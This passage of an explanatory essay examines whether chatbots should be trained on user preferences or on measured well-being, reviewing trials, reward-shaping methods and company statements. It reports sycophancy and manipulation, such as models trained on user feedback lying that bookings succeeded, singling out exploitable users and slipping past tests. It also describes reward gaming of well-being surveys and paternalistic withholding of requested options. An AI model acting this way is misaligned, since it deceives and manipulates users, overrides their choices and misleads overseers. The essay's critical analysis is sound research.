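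In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. So even people who can compare the alternatives may choose a style for how the conversation feels.

Ratings might be more reliable if people gave them after acting on the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of thumbs-up ratings from real conversations, offers some evidence. It finds that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted the user's actions or value judgements. But they were still above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because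 the users did not know it was false. Delaying ratings would therefore help only with mistakes that people eventually notice.

### Using a chatbot or going without

These studies mostly compare one kind of chatbot with another. A preferred chatbot could be no better for users' well-being than the others and still be better than no chatbot, or all of them could be slightly harmful.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports one of the largest early trials, but the results don't settle the question. In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, they ended slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People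 who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. But something else, such as a break-up during the month, could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use.

The same trial slightly supports trusting users. People spent more time with an expressive voice version than with text, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and they were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. However, because that comparison holds usage constant, it leaves out any effect of the extra use the voice caused. Use was also light and partly paid for, since participants received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

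Studies of people's ordinary use last longer but also have difficulty establishing causes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Greater chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. Folk told the news site 404 Media that the relationship runs in both directions, and that other changes in people's lives might explain it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with Character.AI chatbots to lower well-being about a year later, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and they may not be typical.

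Two trials with students reached different conclusions. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

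The other trial found a benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 486 American students, giving some an app called Flourish for six weeks and putting the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel and suggests activities, such as going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also reported feeling less lonely and more resilient. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

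Flourish may have worked better because it sends people back to their friends. But the students who used it had an easier comparison, a waiting list with no activity, and they may have expected to feel better. Most of the differences in how the two groups changed had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, the range in which Kaiser and Lepinteur found that results depend most on the spacing of the scale. Two of the Flourish study's authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. If the benefit is real, it shows that a chatbot designed to raise well-being can do so, but not that users would rate it above a more flattering one.

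The latest trial took chatbots away, as the Facebook trials had done with social media. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned some of them to have their access to AI assistants blocked by a browser extension. The rest served as a control group. Abstaining reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

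This experiment is the best evidence so far that people's ordinary use of AI can make them lonelier, because the people who stopped using it were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence against training AI on users' preferences, because a chatbot that users liked less might take up just as much of the time they could spend with other people.

### What the trials leave open

To test whether training an AI on users' preferences improves their well-being, researchers would vary something that users like and then measure the same people's well-being some time later. Few studies have done both.

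| Study | Evidence of what users like | Measure of well-being | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether they followed advice | Combined score | 2–3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings of each conversation | Emotional and social health | 4 weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings, willingness to return | None | Same session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ratings, and choices by other people | Mood, social satisfaction | 3 weeks |
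| Fang and colleagues | Time spent | Loneliness | 4 weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Ratings | None | 5 days |
| Cachia and colleagues | Days of use | Several scales | 6 weeks |

The trials by Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. come closest to answering this question. In both, the features that people rated higher brought no lasting improvement in how they felt. This doesn't show that the features harmed them; only the drop in social satisfaction suggests harm, and it is small. Users may also benefit in ways these questionnaires don't measure. A chatbot that saves Ruth an evening on her tax return benefits her, even if her loneliness score stays the same. The trials concern companionship and personal advice, so they give little reason to distrust ratings of whether a computer program works or a translation reads well.

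The effects could differ after a year, since Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was still growing when their trial ended. All the trials also excluded people in crisis or included few of them, and a flattering reply might be most dangerous for these people. Most of the trials used models released in 2024. A more capable model may give more helpful advice or be better at saying what people want to hear, and we can't tell which from the old results.

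Averages could also hide the fact that people's preferences are a good guide to what benefits them. Suppose half of users are like Ruth, who prefers a plain chatbot and feels better with it, and half are like Dev, who prefers a warm one and feels better with that. If the gains are equal, a trial that randomly assigned the two chatbots would find no average difference between them, even though everyone prefers the one that is better for them. Researchers could test for this by letting people try both, recording which they preferred, and then randomly giving half of them their favourite and half the other. None of these trials did so. The test matters most for chatbots that adapt to each user, because a company that trains one model for everyone has to rely on average effects anyway.

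## How an AI could be trained on well-being outcomes

To start preference-based training, a company collects many choices like Ruth's between two replies. It then fits a reward model, a separate model that gives each reply a score r, so that the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Finally, the company adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for writing too differently from before. This step works the same way whatever the score measures, so a company could replace raters' preferences with something else.

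Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used an expressed preference as a reward by training Meta's chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Users add one to about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the version that put the most weight on love reactions received 28% more of them than the version that put none. It wrote more cheerfully, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began saying goodbye to users who didn't want to end the conversation.

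The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. They warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from the replies. Well-being is even harder to predict, because a company has to ask users about it, whereas it can see whether they return without asking.

### Rewarding what happens later

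Ruth preferred the reply that called her new job a brave move. A company that trained its AI on outcomes would ignore that preference, ask her some months later how things had turned out, and use her answer as the reward for the conversation.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI provider offer at least one mode that works towards users' long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and the ordinary version would remain for tasks such as coding, where people can judge an answer at once. Users could ask the chatbot to act as a concierge that does what they say, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When it disagreed with them, it would briefly explain why, and they could overrule it.

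One objection is that companies could get the same result more cheaply by redesigning the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break. Anderson and colleagues reply that the redesign would work against a model whose training still rewards pleasing people. Another objection is that following users for weeks is intrusive and gives unreliable data. They accept that following users is difficult, and suggest asking only volunteers and using the answers to evaluate models before using them for training. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and nobody audits this. This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it does not show that the measurements would be good enough to train on.

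They describe three kinds of training signal, which differ mainly in how hard they are to obtain. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being. Suppose someone keeps asking whether a man who rarely answers her messages is interested in her. Replying "They're probably just busy" would comfort her every time and earn good ratings, but after a month she might still be avoiding the truth. A scorer could instead favour replies that help her live with not knowing, invite her to consider his point of view, or offer sympathy without endorsing her interpretation. This method wouldn't require waiting for outcomes, but researchers would first need to show that these behaviours improve people's lives.

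A signal that takes more work to collect comes from a model that predicts, from part of a conversation, how the user will eventually fare. The company needs real outcomes to train this model, but can then use its predictions to work out which replies helped. Comparing whole conversations directly takes the most work. If one user later regrets a decision and another feels that the chatbot helped her see hers clearly, the company trains the chatbot to respond more as it did in the second conversation. The company doesn't have to work out which reply caused the difference, but it must collect later reports for every conversation it compares.

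### Spreading a late reward over a conversation

A single score six months later tells a training algorithm very little about which of many replies deserves the credit. Anderson and colleagues suggest a technique called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and two other computer scientists described in 1999. It gives each reply an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the conversation before the reply, s′ is the conversation after it, and Φ is the predicted outcome at each point. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1, the extra reward is how much the reply raised the predicted outcome.

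Suppose Ruth has a three-turn conversation with a chatbot about the job and later rates the outcome 8 out of 10. Before the chatbot writes anything, the model predicts a rating of 5.

| Chatbot's reply | Prediction before | Prediction after | Later rating | Reward for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the move brave | 5 | 4 | – | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Asks about her friends | 4 | 7 | – | 7 − 4 = 3 |
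| Suggests asking for shorter hours | 7 | 0 | 8 | 8 + 0 − 7 = 1 |

The prediction after the last reply is 0 by convention, because the conversation is over and the real rating replaces it. Shaping gives most of the credit to the question about Ruth's friends, whereas without it the algorithm would have received no reward for the first two replies and 8 for the last.

The rewards add up to 3, which is Ruth's rating of 8 minus the original prediction of 5. The chatbot cannot change the original prediction, so it can raise its total only by raising her actual rating. This is true even if the predictions are wrong. If the model had predicted 9 after the second reply, that reply would have earned 5 and the last one −1, and the total would still be 3. Bad predictions can slow training, but they don't change which conversations get the highest total reward.

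The guarantee holds only if the company collects the real rating. If it saved money by treating the final prediction as the outcome, it would be training the chatbot to raise the predicted rating rather than the real one. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping also does not determine which outcome the company should measure.

In Ruth's case, the choice of outcome would change what the chatbot learns. Rewarding low regret would favour the encouraging reply, since she would take the job again, while rewarding good moods would favour the reply that asked about her friends. Rewarding life satisfaction would favour neither. Anderson and colleagues mention regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs as possible outcomes, and suggest evaluating models with established questionnaires, including one on life satisfaction, but they do not say how to weigh these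 against each other. Waiting longer for the reward avoids some of the errors of quick ratings, but developers would still have to decide which measure to trust when they conflict.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Training is slow if each reward takes months to arrive, and it is unethical to let an AI give people bad advice to see what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *RLHS* by simulating the outcome. They argue that ratings given straight after a conversation depend on what the rater expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has a feature she wants, she will rate the advice highly until she gets the television home and finds the feature missing.

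Their method has four steps:

1. A user, who may be simulated, talks to the chatbot and decides what to do.
2. Another AI model simulates what happens next.
3. An evaluator, who may be a person or an AI model, sees the result and compares the conversation with another one.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons, using the same algorithms as ordinary preference-based training.

The model that simulates the result does not receive the chatbot's sales talk. If the chatbot claims that a television has a sharper screen than it does, the simulated television stays the same, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This advantage remains even if the simulation is inaccurate.

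In the main experiment, simulated customers chose between three products, such as televisions or laptops, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but customers had to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision like this:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked what she needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid

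A customer who needs an 8K screen scores 0.83 if she pays $1,800 for a suitable television when another costs $1,500. If she buys one without an 8K screen, she scores −1, however much she likes it.

Training on immediate ratings made the customers happier with the service, but their purchases got worse. With the small model Llama-2-7B and the researchers' main training algorithm, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase scored −0.71. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average purchase scored 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, instead of a much larger model, the average purchase still scored 0.12.

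They then tested another small model, Llama-3-8B, by randomly assigning 200 people to a version trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
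| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People's ratings before they learned the outcome were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The training also made the model more truthful about other subjects. On one set of tests for made-up information, its average accuracy rose from 44% to 50%, although the training covered only shopping.

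The experiment, however, measures whether a purchase meets the need the customer already had, at a good price, and not whether it makes her happier. Hindsight corrects her false beliefs about the products, much as defenders of informed preferences recommend, but does not change her goals. If she buys exactly the television she wanted at a good price, the purchase gets the highest score, even if she watches it alone every evening and is no happier.

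The method would be difficult to extend to well-being because no table lists how Ruth would feel after a year in her new job, the way one lists whether a television has an 8K screen. A conversation can also affect people directly. A chatbot's advice about televisions matters only through what the customer buys, whereas a kind reply may comfort a lonely person even if she does nothing about it. To capture that effect, the simulation would have to include the reply, and the chatbot could then influence the simulated outcome through what it wrote.

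The simulation would also have to look much further ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much hindsight can miss. Suppose that each month counts γ times as much as the month before, and that the effects of a decision could go on indefinitely. Feedback covering the first n months then misses at most this share of what could be at stake:

γⁿ

If γ is 0.99 per month, feedback on Ruth's first year in the job could miss up to 89% of the job's discounted value, since 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89. This is a worst case, because the first year usually gives some evidence about the second. Still, a method that works for televisions may provide little evidence about careers.

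### Letting users write the target

Liang and colleagues gave their simulated customers fixed needs. In real life, someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that the user should decide. They complain that most AI safety research aims only to prevent harm, and compare this to the period when psychologists studied mental illness but not what makes a life go well. They want AI systems that remain safe and also help people flourish.

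They recognise that people have disagreed about flourishing for more than two thousand years. They discuss theories based on pleasure, desire, lists of goods and virtue, but decline to choose between them. They distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else imposes. One user might want a chatbot that only follows instructions, while another might authorise it to hold her to her long-term aims even when she asks for something else. If Ruth had told it in January that she wanted to see her friends every week, it could remind her of this in June when she asked for help planning another month of late meetings.

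To be trained on well-being outcomes, a chatbot would need a memory, and Laukkonen and colleagues suggest building one that separates people's long-term projects from their impulsive requests. They also want training data that covers long relationships between people and AI systems, to teach models when to disagree and when to step back. They propose measuring the results by following users over time and recording changes in their independence and skills as well as their moods. Because this is slow, they suggest looking for earlier signs that predict later flourishing, such as whether people feel more capable and more connected to others. Another possible sign is whether someone who gets help with a task can later do it alone.

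This approach has a better claim to respect people's judgement than letting a company choose the target. But a goal Ruth writes down in January is also a preference, and may be no better informed than what she wants in June. She may have written it because it sounded admirable, or her circumstances may have changed. The approach therefore trains an AI on people's considered preferences, which may not match how their lives turn out. It also makes training harder, because if Ruth cares most about her friends and Dev about his career, a company cannot reward its chatbot for the same questionnaire score in both cases. The company could weight each person's answers by what that person cares about, as Benjamin's group does in its index, but it would have to learn those weights first.

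### Machines that want people to be happy

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed rewarding machines for human happiness in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He argued that rules would fail to control intelligent machines because rules are always ambiguous, and he wanted the machines to care about people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then treat signs of happiness as a reward and signs of unhappiness as a punishment. They could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and act on those predictions.

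Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might do so by letting unhappy people die. He thought machines should behave more like a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If it learned what a smile is from pictures of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, many rules would sort the pictures correctly, and some would also count a molecular smiley face as a smile. Nobody would notice which rule the machine had learned until it could make such faces. In an earlier email, which Hibbard (2003) answered, Yudkowsky argued that a drug that made people euphoric would also satisfy the measure.

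Hibbard replied that a machine more intelligent than people was unlikely to make a mistake that no person would make. Yudkowsky answered that telling a smiley face from a person is easy, but deciding which should count depends on human values that the pictures don't contain. Today's AI models contain a great deal of information about what people mean by happiness, which makes the smiley-face mistake less likely than it may have seemed. But Yudkowsky also argued that a machine with a perfect understanding of smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. More information about happiness doesn't answer that objection, because the outcome depends on what the training rewards.

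Hibbard later accepted a similar criticism. By 2008 he had changed the AI's goal from signs of happiness to "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that an AI with this goal would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Even a chatbot without superintelligence could raise Ruth's score by persuading her to expect less from her friendships, without improving them.

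### Ranking videos by survey answers

Social media companies have used survey answers on a large scale, though for a narrower purpose. Their systems usually choose what to show people by predicting clicks, views and likes. In 2019, Facebook announced that it was also asking users which posts were worth their time, and using the answers to predict which other posts they would find worthwhile. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow said in 2021 that the site asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give four or five. Most viewers don't rate most of the videos they watch, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given.

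A company could afford to train a chatbot on well-being in the same way, by training a model on a few people's answers and applying it to everyone. These surveys show that this is practical with billions of users. But they ask about one post or video, usually soon after the person has seen it. Someone could give every video five stars and still regret staying up until two in the morning to watch them.

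### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their chatbots should serve users' long-term interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not approve of on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so relying on Claude may be fine, but someone who comes for emotional support should have other people to turn to as well. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because it improves their lives, as a good friend does.

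Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce training examples and rank responses. This trains Claude on judgements about which replies would be good for people. In setting out its concern for users' well-being, Anthropic does not describe rewarding Claude for how they later fare. Its published tests of well-being safeguards also grade replies. In one, Anthropic had newer models take over conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1, but the test could not show whether anyone was better off.

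OpenAI comes closer to describing an outcome. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defines success by whether people have done what they came to do, rather than by time spent or clicks. After withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, the company changed how it uses feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It has also said a council of experts will help it define and measure well-being. The post does not say that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on such measurements.

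OpenAI also looks at whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the choice to return, like any other choice, may not show that people benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

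## What could go wrong in training on reported well-being

If people keep returning to a chatbot that does not benefit them, a company could reward the chatbot for users' reported life satisfaction instead of the number of visits. But a satisfaction score reflects a person's whole life, and one conversation is a very small part of it.

### Finding a small effect

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot raises users' life satisfaction by 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, this is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. By the formula used for the Facebook trials, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level takes this many people in each group:

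n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 6,300

A company with millions of users can get a sample that large, even if only one in twenty people answers the survey and it has to invite 126,000 per group. Surveying the same people before and after would also help. If their two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the sample needed by about half.

Comparing single replies is much harder. Suppose two users picked at random get different replies, and one reply raises satisfaction by 0.1 points more than the other. The difference between the two users' scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, so the user with the better reply will be more satisfied only about 51% of the time. A company that trained on such pairs would reward the worse reply almost half the time.

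A reward model can learn from labels this poor if it has enough of them, because the errors tend to cancel out. But the company would need thousands of people for each kind of reply it compared. The company might learn whether a chatbot should ask about friends when someone mentions a new job, but it could hardly learn which of two wordings is better, because detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

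Changes in narrower outcomes are easier to detect because advice affects them more directly. In the shopping experiment with simulated hindsight, 200 people were enough to show a large fall in regret. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* found, with 625 people, that loneliness fell after two weeks without AI and was still lower two weeks after they started using it again. However, going two weeks without AI is a much bigger change than getting one different reply.

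Narrower outcomes also leave out part of what matters. Regret, for example, misses mistakes that people never notice. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who acted on false beliefs that an AI had endorsed, such as by ending relationships or moving house. Most of them expressed no regret. Training on progress towards a goal would reward a chatbot for helping Ruth get promoted, whether or not the promotion was good for her.

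### Raising the score without improving lives

A chatbot trained on reported well-being could raise people's answers without improving their lives, and a larger sample would not fix this. If finding a dime can raise reported happiness, a chatbot could do the same by being charming just before the survey. It could also lower people's expectations or change which users answer.

Suppose 900 users would rate their lives at 7 and 100 would rate them at 4, for an average of 6.7. If the chatbot annoys half of the unhappy group into leaving before the survey, the average rises to about 6.84. That increase is larger than the 0.1 points the company was looking for, but nobody is better off. Governments could raise a national score similarly, but they would probably have to do it on purpose. A company might never notice that its chatbot was driving unhappy users away, because training reinforces whatever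 came before high scores.

The company can prevent some of this by sending surveys at random times, hiding the dates from the chatbot, and trying to survey everyone who started, including those who left. Lowered expectations are harder to deal with, because they would look like an improvement even if everyone responded and answered honestly.

The usual model of training has a fixed reward function that scores each action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a reward function R_θ, where θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. The designer then has to decide which value of θ to use when scoring actions.

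In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first and scores it −100. Once he has changed, he scores each further step +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then changing him pays off by the third step:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

The table shows what happens under four ways of choosing who does the scoring.

| Who scores each step | Result for Bob |
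|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | Changing him pays off by the third step |
| Bob as he is at the end | Changing him pays off at once |
| Bob as he was at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Every Bob the AI could produce, with a veto for each | The AI does nothing |

Adding up moment-to-moment feelings resembles the first row, asking Ruth months later how things turned out resembles the second, and holding her to goals she wrote down in January resembles the third. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. Each one either rewards influence that people might not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only option. Waiting longer before scoring makes it easier to detect the harm of clickbait, which people enjoy briefly and then come to distrust, but it also gives the AI more time to raise its score by changing Bob.

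These examples prove that the problem can occur, but they don't prove that it is common. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad, because the same numbers would fit a man who hates running until he gets fit. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of which preferences count, and they hope that AI systems can also do this acceptably. One sensible rule would be to allow influence only through accurate information and arguments that the user can check. This would probably rule out much of what changed Bob but still allow the advice to keep running.

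In early experiments reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to encourage harmful wishes and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies, a model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Removing bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in another it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

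Later work with real users found milder versions of the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the overly agreeable GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew. The updated model flattered people and encouraged impulsive actions. When Han and colleagues rewarded Meta's chatbot for getting hearts from users, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often add a heart at the end of a conversation.

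Both companies rewarded immediate reactions, which are easier to influence than a survey answer given a month later. But a chatbot trained on well-being would probably know more about each user. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses many of them share. A chatbot that remembered Ruth's worries could learn which kinds of reassurance work on her.

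### Withholding what users ask for

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to list every job in her field that pays more than $90,000. A chatbot trained on life satisfaction might give her an incomplete list for her own good, leaving out the jobs with the longest hours because people who took such jobs tended to report lower scores.

Declining to answer is only sometimes paternalistic. When someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help her think it through without telling her what to do. This respects her judgement if she hasn't made up her mind. But if she has thought about it for a year and wants a blunt second opinion, more questions would be patronising.

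If Ruth opts in to the well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, she has little reason to complain when the chatbot asks about her friends. But she can overrule the chatbot only if she notices that it disagrees with her. She would notice if it objected to long hours, but not if it left a job off a list. Training on satisfaction alone might reward such omissions as much as open arguments, so a well-being mode would need a separate rule against leaving out relevant options.

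Reading a model's stated aim also gives limited protection. When Williams and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning, that reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A stated concern for Ruth's happiness is therefore weak evidence of what the training rewarded.

Opting in may also be weak evidence of agreement. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people even when they are free to choose, and want outsiders to be able to check those defaults and labels. Few people would want to switch off something called "well-being mode". A company could test how much the default matters by randomly assigning new users to start in one mode or the other. If most people stayed where they started, staying in a mode would be poor evidence that they had agreed to it.

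Even a deliberate choice can leave it unclear what the user wants. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Her earlier instruction achieves little if she can overrule it at once, but if she can't, the assistant is enforcing one of her preferences against another. She could decide in advance that any change to the instruction takes effect the next day, which would stop most impulsive orders without binding her permanently.

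### Privacy and commercial interest

To train on well-being, a company would have to link what people say about their moods, marriages and regrets to their conversations. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, and only from volunteers. But they also want a well-being mode to watch for signs of trouble such as lost sleep or growing distress, which would require examining intimate conversations closely.

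Volunteers cannot consent for everyone else. If a company trains a model to predict volunteers' well-being from their conversations and then applies it to all its users, it will estimate how happy people are even if they refused the survey. Research raises fewer problems because it can be limited to people who agreed. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 users of Claude and found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. A sample of that size is enough to find broad patterns, but splitting it into two equal groups to compare two chatbots would reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 points or more.

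The company also has an interest in the answers. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals, because people who get real help will want to subscribe, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is partly right, since longer conversations cost the company money if people pay a flat monthly fee. But the company still needs them to keep paying, and they may do so out of habit.

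The deactivation trial illustrates how these interests could conflict. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some described asking other people for help when they couldn't use it. If asking a colleague makes people less lonely, a chatbot trained on well-being should sometimes suggest it. A company that found these suggestions lowered subscriptions could quietly change the survey questions or give the score less weight. Publishing what each mode rewards, as Anderson and colleagues recommend, would make this harder, and having an outside body run the survey would make it harder still.

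### Well-being as a test or a limit

A company could avoid many of these problems by continuing to train on preferences and using well-being only to test the result. Before a release, it would randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version and survey them a month later. It would not need to score single replies, and training would not directly reward the model for raising people's survey answers. The company would still indirectly favor versions that raise those answers to some extent if it tried many and released the one with the best score. With 6,300 people per version, the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 0.05 points above average by luck. Testing the winner on new people would remove that error, but it would not rule out a version that raised people's answers without benefiting them.

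OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update shows why a company needs a separate test for sycophancy. The usual evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when users' ratings are good.

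Some tests are faster because they grade a chatbot's behaviour rather than waiting to see how its users fare. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations. The models did what experts considered good for users in 68.7% of the relevant tests, but avoided what experts considered harmful in only 53.1%. The rankings changed with the weights given to different behaviours, and no real users took part. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used real participants in the US, the UK and India, and measured changes in their beliefs and behaviour as well as how often the model used manipulative methods. Tests like this can detect some influence that a well-being survey would record as a benefit.

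Well-being could also serve as a limit during training:

maximise the average preference score, provided that average well-being falls by no more than 0.1 points

Training would not reward the chatbot for raising well-being further, so it would have less incentive to game the survey, except when it was close to the limit. But ruling out a fall of 0.1 points requires surveying about as many people as detecting one, so the company could check only occasionally whether the chatbot was within the limit.

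Limits on behaviour are easier to apply because a company can check them in every reply. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, which preference training alone may not provide. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts written to elicit replies that make users' judgements for them. Choosing the reply that the model scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, did not make such behaviour much more or less common.

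A limit on well-being has an advantage over a target because the company doesn't have to decide how much each measure counts. It could require that life satisfaction, mood and loneliness all stay about the same or improve. But the more measures it uses, the more likely it is that one will seem to get worse by chance. If each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance of at least one. A real fall could also be hard to interpret. If a new version helped many people like Ruth into jobs they would choose again, their average mood might still drop below the limit, and the company would have to decide whether to hold the new version back for that reason.
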